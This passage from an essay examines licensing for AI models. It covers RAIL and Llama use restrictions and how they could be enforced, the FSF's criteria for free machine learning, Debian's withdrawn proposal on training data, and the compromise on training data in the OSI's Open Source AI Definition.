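| A firm based in Berlin builds a product on a multimodal model | Forbidden | No clause against it |
| Someone posts the model's text without a label | Forbidden only if they pass it off as human | Forbidden |

RAIL clauses also apply to later versions of a model. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include the same restrictions as an enforceable provision in their agreement with the next user. BigScience defines a modified version broadly enough to include a new model trained on the original's output to perform similarly. Suppose one developer releases a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third trains a small model to imitate the fine-tuned one. The third developer's users are still subject to the original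 restrictions, even though their model may contain none of the first model's weights.

According to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, redistributors may choose any licence they like as long as it includes the RAIL clauses. The version from BigCode, a related project, is looser and also accepts similar restrictions that accomplish the same purpose.

The wording can restrict people its drafters probably wanted to help. One item forbids generating information for use in the "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes". The licence's example is predicting that someone will commit fraud or another crime, so the target seems to be governments that profile people. Read literally, the clause also stops a charity from using the model to help refugees write their asylum applications. A court might read it more narrowly, but a cautious charity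 would choose another model.

### The case for use restrictions

Defenders of RAIL argue that developers who publish a model bear some responsibility for the harm they can foresee, even though they no longer control how others use it. The group behind RAIL describes this as a moral dilemma that can discourage researchers from sharing their work. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), some of whom belong to that group, make the fullest argument in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. Not every research team can afford a custom legal agreement, they argue, so without a ready-made licence, teams must often choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. If the alternative is no release, a restricted model gives users more than they would otherwise have.

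They also argue that governments are best placed to deal with a new technology in the long term, but that the law lags behind in the short term while models improve quickly. Laws are also too general to account for one model's weaknesses. A translation model with a high error rate is harmless when people use it for fun, but dangerous for medical or legal documents. Its developers can know this and restrict those uses in the licence.

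The translation example is good because the likely culprit is a careless hospital rather than a criminal. But a clear warning would give the hospital the same information without restricting anybody. McDuff and colleagues reply that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's limits, have no enforcement mechanism. Their argument therefore depends on whether licences can be enforced any better.

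McDuff and colleagues concede that the present variety of licences confuses people. They compared seven licences and sorted the clauses into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, but only some restricted medical or military uses. They also interviewed four developers who had released models or software under such licences. One had avoided modifying an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the two apart. The researchers propose an online tool that starts with a mandatory set of standard clauses and lets developers add others by subject.

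Standard clauses would be easier to read, but they wouldn't resolve Stallman's worry about accumulating lists of restrictions, because developers would still choose different clauses. McDuff and colleagues themselves expect that software built from parts under several such licences will most likely have to comply with the stricter set of restrictions.

Many developers nevertheless adopted these licences. McDuff and colleagues counted the models on Hugging Face that had a licence attached:

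| Date | Repositories under RAIL | Share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

By the last date, only the permissive Apache licence was more common than RAIL, with 38%. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence. McDuff and colleagues attribute RAIL's growth to a few prominent projects and the models derived from them. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, came out under such a licence, and anyone who published a fine-tuned version had to keep the restrictions. The growth therefore doesn't reflect 41,700 separate decisions to choose RAIL. When the researchers counted downloads instead of repositories, RAIL fell to fourth place.

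Meta has since moved the other way with at least one model. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that Llama's "janky license" was becoming much more of a liability, because developers could now choose strong rivals such as Qwen and DeepSeek. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Competition can evidently remove use restrictions even while people still disagree about them. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, called Muse Glimmer's licence "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions", but added that Meta had released only the weights (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026).

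### The FSF on RAIL

The FSF answered the defenders in an April 2026 post by its licensing and compliance manager. According to a summary that wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, the FSF's basic argument is that any licence that denies users their freedom is nonfree and unethical by definition. That will persuade only people who already accept the definition, but the longer passages in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* contain further arguments.

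One objection to RAIL licences is that they restrict users rather than developers. They do not require developers to provide what users need to control their computing, which for the FSF includes the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the software's source code. A developer can therefore release a model under RAIL, keep the power that comes from withholding these things, and still advertise the release as responsible, which the FSF calls unethical marketing.

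This is a fair criticism of the word "responsible", but it doesn't distinguish RAIL from permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which don't require anybody to publish training data either. The complaint is about what developers leave out of a release, and it would still apply if they removed every use restriction from the licence.

The FSF also argues that a ban deprives people of a program they could have used for the common good, as the asylum charity shows. It would rather fight injustice by other means, such as public support for software that respects freedom and strong copyleft licences held by organisations that can afford to enforce them. Copyleft requires anyone who redistributes a program to pass on the same freedoms.

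### Detecting and punishing a breach

Vague wording is the most obvious weakness of these clauses. BigScience's list forbids using a model to "disparage" others, which could cover a harsh restaurant review. *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (Mitchell, 2023), a response to the lawyer Kate Downing's criticism of the enforceability of RAIL's use rules, challenges the idea that vagueness makes a licence term void. Vague terms can still have legal effect, and courts often have to decide what they mean. Until a court does, the uncertainty most affects careful users, who avoid anything the clause might cover.

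A developer also has to discover the breach. A company that offers a model through its own servers can see what customers ask for and close their accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with the copies they download. Meta therefore has to rely largely on other people to report violations, and its policy provides an e-mail address for this. BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. However, a file of weights contains no instructions, so it can't connect to the internet or switch itself off, and a user who runs it offline can ignore the clause.

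Somebody then has to sue to enforce the restrictions. The people harmed by a misuse are not usually parties to the licence, so this falls to the developer, who may have little reason to sue. Meta, for example, would find it hard to show that it lost money because a stranger used Llama to write spam. Meta can at least terminate the licence of a user who breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. BigScience's licence has no equivalent clause for misuse. It describes the copyright licence as irrevocable, but also as subject to the other terms. In an earlier post on Open RAIL-M, Mitchell (2023) wondered how far the drafters meant to pursue unethical users and how far they meant to express concern, since they could have done more in the terms.

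A clause that only expresses concern may still be useful. The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses* presents these licences partly as a way to build a respectful culture in which people share models and acknowledge their limits. A hospital with a legal department may obey a clause that nobody would enforce. The clauses may also protect the developer. One Slashdot reader suggested that their real purpose is to let Meta tell a court that it had not authorised a bully to use its software.

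Meta's 700-million-user threshold protects its business and is much easier to enforce than the clauses that protect the public. The number is precise, only a few companies exceed it, those companies often publish their user figures, and Meta has a commercial reason to enforce it.

### What binds a downloader

All this assumes that the developer has a legal right to enforce. Software licences normally rest on copyright, which applies even to people who never agreed to the licence. Anyone who copies a program needs the owner's permission, and may be infringing if they break the conditions of that permission. But copyright generally protects what a person has created, and it may not cover a file of weights, because nobody chose the individual numbers in it.

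The law is unsettled on whether copyright covers model weights. A contributor to the OSI forum thread *Case-in-Point* writes that in some jurisdictions the results of AI training certainly fall outside copyright, which leaves the validity of open-source licences for them unclear. A single forum post that doesn't name the jurisdictions shows only that people who work on these licences take the problem seriously. Developers might argue that their choices of data and training settings make the weights a creative work, or they might rely on other rights. Meta's licence covers its "intellectual property or other rights" without specifying which.

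Even if copyright does protect weights, it may be a weak basis for banning a particular use. Copyright mainly concerns copying, adapting and distributing a work, not what somebody does with it afterwards. Stallman thinks use restrictions stretch copyright dangerously, and asks whether readers would like books to come with conditions on how they may use the information inside.

If copyright doesn't protect weights, the developer has to rely mainly on contract. Contracts can impose a much wider range of restrictions, so the GNU Project is especially wary of licences based on them. But a contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Someone who clicks "I Accept" on Meta's website has probably entered into a contract. Under Meta's licence, using the model also counts as agreeing, but that is less convincing for someone who never saw the terms.

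If someone accepts the licence and then breaches it by posting the weights on a file-sharing site without any terms, the developer can sue that person. But anyone who downloads that copy has agreed to nothing, and if copyright doesn't protect the weights, they need no permission to use them. RAIL depends on every distributor passing on the restrictions, so one careless or hostile distributor can leave everyone who gets the model from them unbound by those restrictions.

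The same gap would affect copyleft, the FSF's preferred remedy, because copyleft also relies on copyright. If weights have no copyright, a copyleft licence can't force anybody to share an improved version of them. Developers who use permissive licences have much less to lose, because those licences place few conditions on users.

### Why the FSF treats copyleft differently

Copyleft licences, such as the FSF's GNU General Public License, also impose conditions. One reader commenting on Slashdot's report on the RAIL post said that the FSF has historically favoured licences that restrict actions it considers harmful. The comparison has some merit, because RAIL passes its list of bans from one recipient to the next much as copyleft passes on the four freedoms.

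The GNU Project argues that copyleft protects users' freedoms instead of limiting them. People may run a copyleft program for any purpose and change it privately without telling anyone. If they redistribute it, they may not add restrictions that deny others these freedoms. In *Freedom or Power?*, Kuhn and Stallman distinguish freedom, which is control over one's own affairs, from power, which is control over other people's. On this view, copyleft takes away only the power to make someone else's copy nonfree.

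The FSF applies the rule to all restrictions, including well-meant ones. Since 2007 its licence has let users delete further restrictions that a developer tries to add, according to an FSF statement quoted in Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses*. This makes copyleft and RAIL hard to combine. McDuff and colleagues note that developers may be unable to release a project under an OpenRAIL licence if it depends on code under the GNU licence.

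The boundary is not exact, because the GNU Project also accepts licences that require people to publish the source code of versions they put into public use. This rule can affect a company that only runs a program on its own server and never distributes copies. But the company can always comply by publishing the code and still use the program for any purpose, whereas the doctor who wants a model to interpret test results can comply with BigScience's licence only by not using the model for that.

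## The stricter standard: the Free Software Foundation and Debian

The FSF could reject the Llama and RAIL licences under rules it applies to any program. Those rules are less helpful when a developer releases a model under a permissive licence but withholds the training data. The FSF has been working on separate criteria for machine learning since 2024, and in 2025 the developer Mo Zhou asked Debian to vote on the same problem. The FSF's criteria and Zhou's proposal would both require the training data to be released.

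### What the FSF asks for

On 22 October 2024 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) announced a working group on machine learning and published its preliminary conclusions. According to the FSF's monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), a machine learning application is free only if its software is free and its training data and related scripts respect all users, following the four freedoms. Users must therefore be free to change and republish the dataset as well as the program. Text that anyone can read on the web may not qualify, because its author might not let others republish it.

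Zoë Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, and Krzysztof Siewicz, its licensing and compliance manager, explained the work in February 2025 at FOSDEM, a developers' conference in Brussels. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, they list things besides software that people may need in order to study or change a model, including the training and testing data, the model's structure, its starting values, and settings such as the batch size (the number of examples the training code processes at a time). They say these elements have no equivalent of source code. The FSF therefore bases its position on what users need to control their computing, not on whether weights or data count as source.

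Kooyman and Siewicz say users need to be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as fine-tune it, which they call incremental training. In the recording, the Free Software Foundation's speakers gave the example of a model that has learned a bias, which they believed incremental training could not remove. A few minutes later, they listed whether it could as a question they still had to answer. The experiments on unlearning lend their belief some support, although erasing memorised passages is a different task from correcting a bias.

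A contributor to the OSI forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* gives another reason to require the data. For many models, most of the work seems to go into collecting and curating the dataset, and outsiders can't contribute to that work if they can't see the data. The contributor finds it ironic that the free software camp now protects collaboration better than the open source camp, which used to advertise it.

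The FSF does not plan to add other social goals to its criteria. When someone at FOSDEM asked about environmental damage, the speakers replied that the definition would probably not address it. They might like such a limit, but they could not call an application that had one free. Stallman rejected licences that prohibit torture for the same reason.

The final criteria do not seem to have appeared. Ermert reports in *Richard Stallman* that Stallman said at a talk in Munich that they were close to release. In June 2026 an AI-generated summary on PulseAugur reported that the working group had finished and that the Free Software Foundation (FSF) was drafting a definition. It added that a free application must include the model's parameters and let users redistribute them. The summary otherwise repeats the 2024 conclusions, so it is weak evidence of progress since then. The leading items in the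 December issue of the FSF's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) cover Android, holiday shopping and GNU software, but no machine learning criteria.

### Data that nobody should publish

A model that diagnoses disease may be trained on patients' records, and the FSF accepts keeping those records private as a valid moral reason for withholding training data. In the passage quoted on the OSI forum, the FSF says it would still call the whole application nonfree, but that using it "could be ethically excusable".

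This is a considerable concession from an organisation that urges people to refuse nonfree programs. In a forum reply, someone writing from OSI's side cites it as evidence that the two organisations nearly agree, since the FSF has admitted a grey area and does not treat data as source code in the usual sense. But the FSF judges separately whether the application is free and whether people may use it, and it admits a grey area only on the question of use.

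The FSF also sets conditions for the excuse. According to a passage quoted by FOSS Force (2025), the component software must be free, and users must receive the application in a form that "reasonably and flexibly supports" incremental training, retraining from scratch, or both. A hospital could then adapt a diagnostic model to its own scanners, or train a new one on its own patients' scans, without seeing any other patients' scans. This requirement is weaker than the one for a free application, for which incremental training alone is not enough.

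| Application | Free? | Could using it be excusable? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is free, including the training data | Yes | No excuse needed |
| Diagnostic model with free software; patient records withheld; hospitals can fine-tune it | No | Possibly |
| The same model, but hospitals can neither fine-tune nor retrain it | No | No |
| Language model whose developer withholds the data to stay ahead of competitors | No | The medical exception does not cover it |

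These conditions were provisional, and at FOSDEM Kooyman and Siewicz still listed as an open question whether using an application without available training data can be morally justified. An audience member raised the case of software that detects images of child sexual abuse, which is harder than the medical case because developers need such images to train the software but must not distribute them. The speakers didn't say whether people should use it, but said that accepting labels like "almost free" starts to erode the possibility of full freedom. They hoped a strict criterion would push developers to find methods that protect privacy, and thought that giving people a way out would be too easy.

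That hope is reasonable for some medical data, since patients can consent to publication, but it is hard to see how it could work for the abuse images. The speakers compared the situation to that of programs written in Java before a free implementation of Java existed. Those programs could be free themselves, but they were "trapped" because they depended on something nonfree. Programmers eventually freed them by writing a replacement for Java, but a hospital's records can't be replaced that way.

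### A free book in Anthropic's training data

In March 2026 the FSF applied its position to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and does not release its models. Authors had sued the company for downloading books from pirate libraries to train its models. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, led to a settlement. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* explains that the FSF received a notice because the books included *Free as in Freedom*, Sam Williams's biography of Stallman. The FSF holds a copyright in the book, which is available under the GNU Free Documentation License, a copyleft licence for texts.

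In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the FSF urged Anthropic and other developers who train on huge downloaded datasets to give every user what the FSF thinks they need to control the model, including the complete training inputs. It said that if it took part in a copyright lawsuit and found its copyright and licence violated, it would ask for user freedom as compensation. It also described itself as a small organisation that has to pick its battles, so Slashdot's word "threatens" is too strong.

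This would face several difficulties as a legal claim. The court had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no licence. The remaining dispute was about how Anthropic obtained them, and there the FSF may have less to complain of than other copyright owners, because its licence lets people copy this book for free. Slashdot readers also pointed out that even if a model counts as a work derived from the book, copyleft would oblige Anthropic to share it on the same terms only with people who receive a copy, and Anthropic's customers don't receive one.

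The FSF's demand makes more sense as a statement of what it thinks developers owe their users. But Anthropic could not lawfully meet it alone, because the training inputs include other people's books, and permission to train on a book doesn't include permission to give it to every customer. A judge later approved the settlement. According to the Free Speech Center, Anthropic's lawyer said that more than 91% of the authors and publishers it covered had claimed their share of the payment. The FSF, by contrast, had said it would ask for user freedom.

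### Mo Zhou's proposal to Debian

Debian has to decide which files to distribute, whether or not there is philosophical agreement. Its developers can settle such matters by a general resolution, a vote of the whole project. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that discussion of Zhou's proposal began on 21 April 2025 and that eight other developers seconded it. Under the proposal, a model released "without original training data or program" would fail the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) even if its licence met them, so Debian could not include it in the main archive. The proposal left open whether Debian could carry it in the separate non-free section.

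In the rationale that Debian published with the proposal, Zhou starts from the preferred-form test and treats the training data and program as the source code. His most useful examples are changes for which he thinks the weights are not enough, such as replacing the tokenizer to support a new language, letting the model take in longer texts, or improving its architecture. He argues that if Debian recognised only fine-tuning, it would exclude the minority of users who can change a model more deeply. Some of these changes are more feasible without the original data than he suggests, since developers have extended the length of text that released models can handle by training them further on other data. Having the original data still makes them easier.

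Zhou also makes a security argument, which matters particularly to Debian because it repairs the software it ships. If a model turns out to be unsafe or discriminatory, people without the training data can only replace the file or apply a change to its weights that only the original developer understands. Debian would have to trust that developer, whereas its own volunteers can read and correct the faulty code in an ordinary program. They could partly repair a model by fine-tuning it, but they would struggle to find the cause of the fault.

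He also argues that a new model trained on substitute data is an imitation of the original, not a reproduction. Without the original data, he adds, nobody can check whether a model was trained on code under the GNU General Public License, or whether it copies that code without including the licence.

### Storing the data

The proposal's wording left open whether training data had to be in Debian's main archive. Ian Jackson, who supported the proposal, wrote in *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* that he took it to require both the training data and the training software to be there. This surprised geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN. Publishing a dataset somewhere is much easier than putting it in Debian, because Debian relies on servers around the world, called mirrors, to keep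 copies of its archive.

Stefano Zacchiroli had already asked about this in reply to an earlier draft, as geofft recounts. Debian could add the datasets to the existing source packages, make separate packages for them, set up separate storage, or refer users to sites outside its control. The first two options could overwhelm the mirrors. The training data that Liu and colleagues indexed for Olmo contains 4.6 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 18 terabytes of text for one family of models. Referring users elsewhere would avoid overloading the mirrors, but the data could disappear while Debian was still distributing the model.

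A publicly available dataset can still fail the DFSG because of its licences, for example if it includes code that nobody may use commercially. The training software might also need CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system for running calculations on its chips, even if the finished model runs without it. As geofft points out, Zhou's text didn't specify whether such a model could enter the main archive.

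### A stricter counter-proposal

Thorsten Glaser answered most of these questions in a rival proposal, *[RFC] Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). He wanted Debian to hold models to the same standard of freedom as everything else in its archive, and his rules go well beyond Zhou's.

| Question | Zhou | Glaser |
|---|---|---|
| Must all the training data have a free licence to enter main? | Not specified | Yes |
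| Must the training software be in main? | Jackson thought so | Yes |
| Must others be able to repeat the training? | Not specified as a test | Yes, with an effectively identical result, unless the training happens while Debian builds the package |
| Can a failing model go in non-free? | Left open | Only if its developer obtained the data legally and honoured every licence |
| What about software written with a model's help? | Not covered | It can be no freer than the model |

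For practical reasons, Glaser did not require Debian to train every model while building a package, or a repeated training run to match the original bit for bit. But he still wanted experts to find no functional differences between the results. That test is demanding for large models because even their creators find it hard to get the same result twice.

His rule on copyright notices would also be hard to meet. Each package would have to include the notices from all its training inputs, except those already packaged separately. Olmo's data contains 3.2 billion documents. If each needed a notice of only 50 bytes, the notices would take up 160 gigabytes.

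The last row of the table would affect even software that does not run models. Glaser regards a generative model as something like a compiler or a lossy compression program, so its output derives from its training data. If a programmer used a nonfree model to help write a text editor, Debian could not put the editor in main. geofft calls this hugely impractical, because coding assistants are so popular that at least one package already in Debian probably contains code written with one. Debian might have to audit its existing packages and ask outside projects to reject such contributions.

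geofft also doubts that the rule would serve free software. Free software developers often study how a proprietary system behaves and then write a compatible replacement. If Debian took a very broad view of what counts as a derived work, it could strengthen the argument that such replacements infringe copyright. Other LWN readers suggested a strict rule for the time being, with an expiry date of perhaps five years, so that it would not become permanent by default while the courts were still deciding.

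### Why Debian did not vote

Zhou withdrew his proposal on 8 May 2025, less than three weeks after the discussion opened. In the message quoted in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he wrote that the community was "underprepared to vote on this". He said that people who disagreed needed more time to write alternatives, and that the result would be less convincing without other options on the ballot. He thought he might need a couple of months to develop a second attempt.

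Zhou wanted his text back on the ballot if another proposal suddenly gained enough sponsors. Branden, a developer who replied to him, doubted that Debian's constitution allowed a conditional withdrawal. Sam Hartman reduced the risk by withdrawing a rival option that had too few sponsors anyway. In *Withdrawing my option*, Hartman (2025) apologised to Zhou because months of work had stopped when nobody else was ready.

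The withdrawal therefore neither rejected the strict standard nor endorsed open weights. The proposal had eight seconders, enough to reach a ballot, but that is little evidence of how the whole project would have voted. Debian's page for the resolution records the withdrawal and no result.

### Can a capable model meet the standard?

The main objection to the FSF's criteria and Zhou's proposal is that almost no capable model can satisfy them. Bradley Kuhn, whose criticism of OSI the FSF reprinted in its 2024 newsletter, says OSI saw no point in publishing a definition that no existing AI system could meet. If every model people use is nonfree, the label doesn't help them choose between them.

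The factual part of this objection is nearly true of large language models. A typical open-weight release leaves out the training data. Even a developer who publishes everything may fail the FSF's test, because publishing other people's web pages does not give users the right to redistribute them. But in August 2026 Stallman told Hall, in *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, that since January he had heard of one language model that seemed to be released with freedom, including its training inputs. If that proved true, he said, the FSF would describe it as free.

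Kooyman and Siewicz answer that machine learning is much broader than language models. Many smaller systems have datasets of a manageable size, and they expect these systems to become more common. They don't want to lower a standard meant to last another 40 years because of how developers build one kind of system today. In *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), the Software Freedom Conservancy likewise presents a statement on AI coding tools as an aspiration.

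Even if no language model qualified, the standard could still be correct. The four freedoms describe what users need to control their computing, and those needs don't depend on how many developers meet them. When Stallman announced GNU in 1983, he set out to build a free operating system that did not yet exist. A complete one became possible only after the Linux kernel came under a free licence in 1992. He would have had no reason to start the project if he had defined freedom by what computer companies already offered.

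Stallman's own account suggests that this comparison is weakest on resources. He told Hall that in those early years the only obstacle to developing free software was usually the work of writing the code, "and that work we could do". Volunteers can't write billions of documents, and few can pay for the computing power to train a large model on them. They depend on authors who release text under free licences and on organisations that own many chips. Siewicz said that a lot of unrestricted data exists, but he did not estimate whether there is enough for a highly capable language model.

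A standard that few models meet can be correct and still give developers little encouragement. Under a yes-or-no test, a developer who publishes the training code and most of the data fails, just like one who publishes only the weights. The FSF worries instead that developers will use any exemption they are given. Debian's archive partly avoids the all-or-nothing result, because a model that fails the DFSG might still go in the non-free section, where people can install it knowing what it lacks.

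Neither the history of GNU nor a separate section of an archive helps when training data must stay private. Developers can work towards a free language model by collecting freely licensed text, but developers of a model trained on confidential patient records can't meet the standard by working harder. For them, the important part of the FSF's criteria is when using a nonfree application is excusable, which Kooyman and Siewicz had not yet settled.

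## The Open Source AI Definition and its compromise on training data

While the FSF insisted on free training data, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) looked for a standard that some existing models could meet. On 28 October 2024 it released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). To call a system open source under OSAID, a developer must publish its weights and training code but may describe some of the training data instead of releasing it. About 20 organisations endorsed the text at launch, including Mozilla and the Linux company SUSE. Within three days, Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy called for the definition's repeal.

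### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative took OSAID's four freedoms from the free software definition and applied them to AI systems. Freedom 1, for example, covers inspecting a system's components and changing its output. Freedom 0 alone excludes the Llama and RAIL licences.

Users also need the preferred form for modification. For machine learning, OSAID says this has three parts:

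- **Code.** Developers must release the complete source code used to train and run the system, under OSI-approved licences. This includes the code that filtered and processed the data.
- **Parameters.** Developers must release the weights under "OSI-approved terms". Checkpoints appear only as an example of what they might include.
- **Data information.** Developers must describe the training data in enough detail for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system".

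The code clause goes further than the original Open Source Definition, which doesn't require an open compiler. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) explains in its FAQ that compilers follow common standards and training code does not, so a user without the developer's training code could not easily substitute another. OSI chose the word "terms" for the weights because nobody yet knows whether weights need a copyright licence, but it still expects an explicit statement that everyone may use them freely.

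These requirements still apply if a developer claims to release only a model or only weights. "Open Source weights" must come with the same code and data information as a whole system, so weights released alone under the Apache licence would not meet the definition.

Data information has three components. Developers must describe all the data, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the publicly available data and say where to get it, and do the same for data that third parties supply, even for a fee. In an earlier release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition*, the Open Source Initiative required "a detailed description" of the data. It changed this to "the complete description" in version 1.0.

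### Four classes of data

OSI sorts training data into four classes by what the law lets people do with it. A hospital could, for example, train a model to find tumours in scans using data from all four.

| Class | The hospital's data | What OSI expects |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Scans that a university released under a free licence | Share the data |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Medical web pages | Say where to find it |
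| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | An image archive that a company sells | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable: the developer can't legally share it | The hospital's own patient records | Describe it in detail |

The description of the patient records must be good enough for a second hospital to create a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. That hospital would also receive the weights and all the code, so it could fine-tune the model or train a new one. Someone without patient records could train on the other three classes of data.

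Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, objects to the third class. He told ITPro, in *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, that if data is not freely available to everyone, "it is not the same as 'open source'". OSI compares such data to a part that people must buy to build an open hardware design. The comparison works as long as the seller will sell to anyone, but a company that sells a unique archive can refuse a competitor or raise the price.

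OSI's explanation of the definition also requires more than the definition does. The requirement to share open data comes from the frequently asked questions, where OSI writes that such data "must be shared" and counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form. The definition requires only descriptions and lists. If a company paid doctors to write 50,000 practice dialogues and owned the copyright, it could lawfully publish them, but the definition's wording would apparently let it describe them without releasing them. OSI could fix this by moving one sentence from the frequently asked questions into the definition.

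### How the working groups voted

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on the question in 2022. According to its final report on the process, it first proposed to finish in 2025, but its partners feared that the term would lose its meaning by then, or that EU regulators would write their own definition. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required the definition to come with examples of real systems that met it.

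More than 50 volunteers from about 30 countries took part in a process OSI called co-design, meaning that the people who build, use or are affected by AI systems help write the rules. In early 2024 volunteers formed four groups, each of which examined one system: the language models Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, and the computer vision library OpenCV. Each group voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share its system.

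OSI added up the votes and ranked the components. Training code, inference code, architecture and weights came out as "required", data preparation code as "likely required" and training datasets as "maybe required". OSI then set the cutoff for mandatory components just above the datasets. It has said that the cutoff was arbitrary and was meant to test whether a definition without mandatory data would still exclude models like Llama.

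Sam Johnston, who works on AI at the volunteer research lab Kwaai, found a mistake in the count. Members of the Llama 2 group could vote −1 on a component, cancelling somebody else's vote, but members of the other groups could not. In the OSI forum thread *We heard you*, OSI's staff told him "you are in fact right" and agreed that the groups' totals could not simply be added together. The facilitator explained that negative votes had made the process too complicated, so the organisers dropped them after the first group. Two of that group's members worked for Meta, and a commenter in the same thread complained that one of them, a lawyer, always voted against requiring data.

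OSI says in its final report that it removed the negative votes, recounted and got the same results. Johnston maintains that a correct count would have made the data a requirement. He pointed out that 16 experts had voted 27 times to require training datasets. The disagreement is partly about how many votes should make a component "required", which a recount can't settle. More than half of the votes for the datasets concerned the freedom to study, which weights alone support least.

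OSI still cites the vote as evidence that code matters more than data for modifying a system, and says that the later validation phase confirmed this. But that phase checked which models would meet a draft of the definition, not what people need to modify a model. Johnston's *The Missing Third Leg* quotes OSI as saying at a public meeting that the results were never meant to be "scientific, nor representative, nor democratic". If so, the vote is weak evidence for either side.

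### Which models passed

Volunteers then set out to check 13 systems against drafts of the definition, mostly in May 2024. OSI published these results:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

Pythia passed and Llama did not, as OSI had hoped. However, most volunteers couldn't complete their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documents. LLM360 also assessed its own models, Amber and CrystalCoder. OSI describes the results as a learning exercise and says they don't certify anything.

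Falcon shows how much depends on the reviewer's judgement. While a draft was open for comment, the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* reported that Falcon would fail even with a better licence, because its developer had not shared data information. In the final report, Falcon failed only because of its licence. Reviewers may have found more documents in the meantime, but two readings of the same requirement evidently led to opposite conclusions.

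The five models that passed are all text or code models. None was trained on patient records, so the exercise did not test the medical case OSI uses to justify the compromise.

### Why OSI did not require all the data

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) main reason for the compromise is that laws often let developers train on data but not share it. OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of EU copyright law, which permits training on protected works but not redistributing them. Patients may also agree to let a hospital train a helpful model on their records, but not publish the records.

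The law also differs by country. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public dataset that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement in the United States, although sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. OSI asks whether a full-data rule would make such a model open source only in Japan. It also asks whether a model would stop being open source if its dataset disappeared, and what would happen to applications built on it.

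Sometimes there is no single dataset to publish. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train a shared model, each on its own records, and pass on only the changes to the model's weights. A rule that required the dataset would exclude every model made this way.

OSI concludes from these cases that a full-data rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of systems that developers can train on open data alone. Developers of closed models would keep training on everything they could get, and OSI wants open developers to compete on equal terms. It adds that developers who disclose their sources already take a greater legal risk than those who don't, because disclosure makes it easier for copyright owners to sue.

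The argument is right that training data is hard to redistribute. Pythia and OLMo are among the most open language models, and OSI thinks the legal status of both their datasets is uncertain. The prediction that the weaker rule would make open source AI more than a niche is less convincing. In a January 2025 presentation, *What is Open Source AI*, Stefano Maffulli listed the objection that none of the top commercial releases met the definition. Privacy law doesn't explain that, because it doesn't stop companies from publishing their training code.

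An article published by All Things Open, which runs open source conferences, goes further and warns that requiring developers to release their datasets could force them to break copyright law. But a definition can't force anyone to publish data. A hospital that couldn't share its records could still release a model trained on them without calling it "open source", so the dispute is partly over whether such a model should be called that.

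Johnston proposes a middle way, which is to require only that people can get the data to train on it. He agrees that requiring an open licence for every document would leave very few models. His rule would admit many models trained on the public web, but not the hospital's. He accepts that a model would lose its open source status if its data disappeared, and compares it to a Linux distribution whose source code server has gone down. The comparison is too optimistic, because the distributor can put the source code on another server, while a court may forbid anyone to host the dataset again.

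### The charge that it weakens "open source"

Kuhn objects that OSAID does not let the public reproduce the scientific process by which developers build these systems. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), he writes that he could once tell people that anything OSI called open source gave them all the rights they deserved. He could no longer say so, and wanted OSI to reissue the definition as recommendations.

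Kuhn admits that he doesn't know whether freely licensed, public training data is the only way to respect users' rights, and expects a good answer to take at least a decade. Maffulli put this passage on a slide headed "Not solved by others", next to the FSF's statement that using some nonfree medical models could be excusable. That is a fair answer to critics who think the right rule is obvious, but not to Kuhn, whose uncertainty is why he thinks OSI published too soon.

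OSI said it hurried because companies were already misusing the term and legislators needed a definition. Kuhn replies that OSI has no trademark on "open source" and so could not stop Meta from misusing it. He also thinks the decision will be hard to reverse, because once developers rely on version 1.0, a stricter version would take the name away from systems that already have it.

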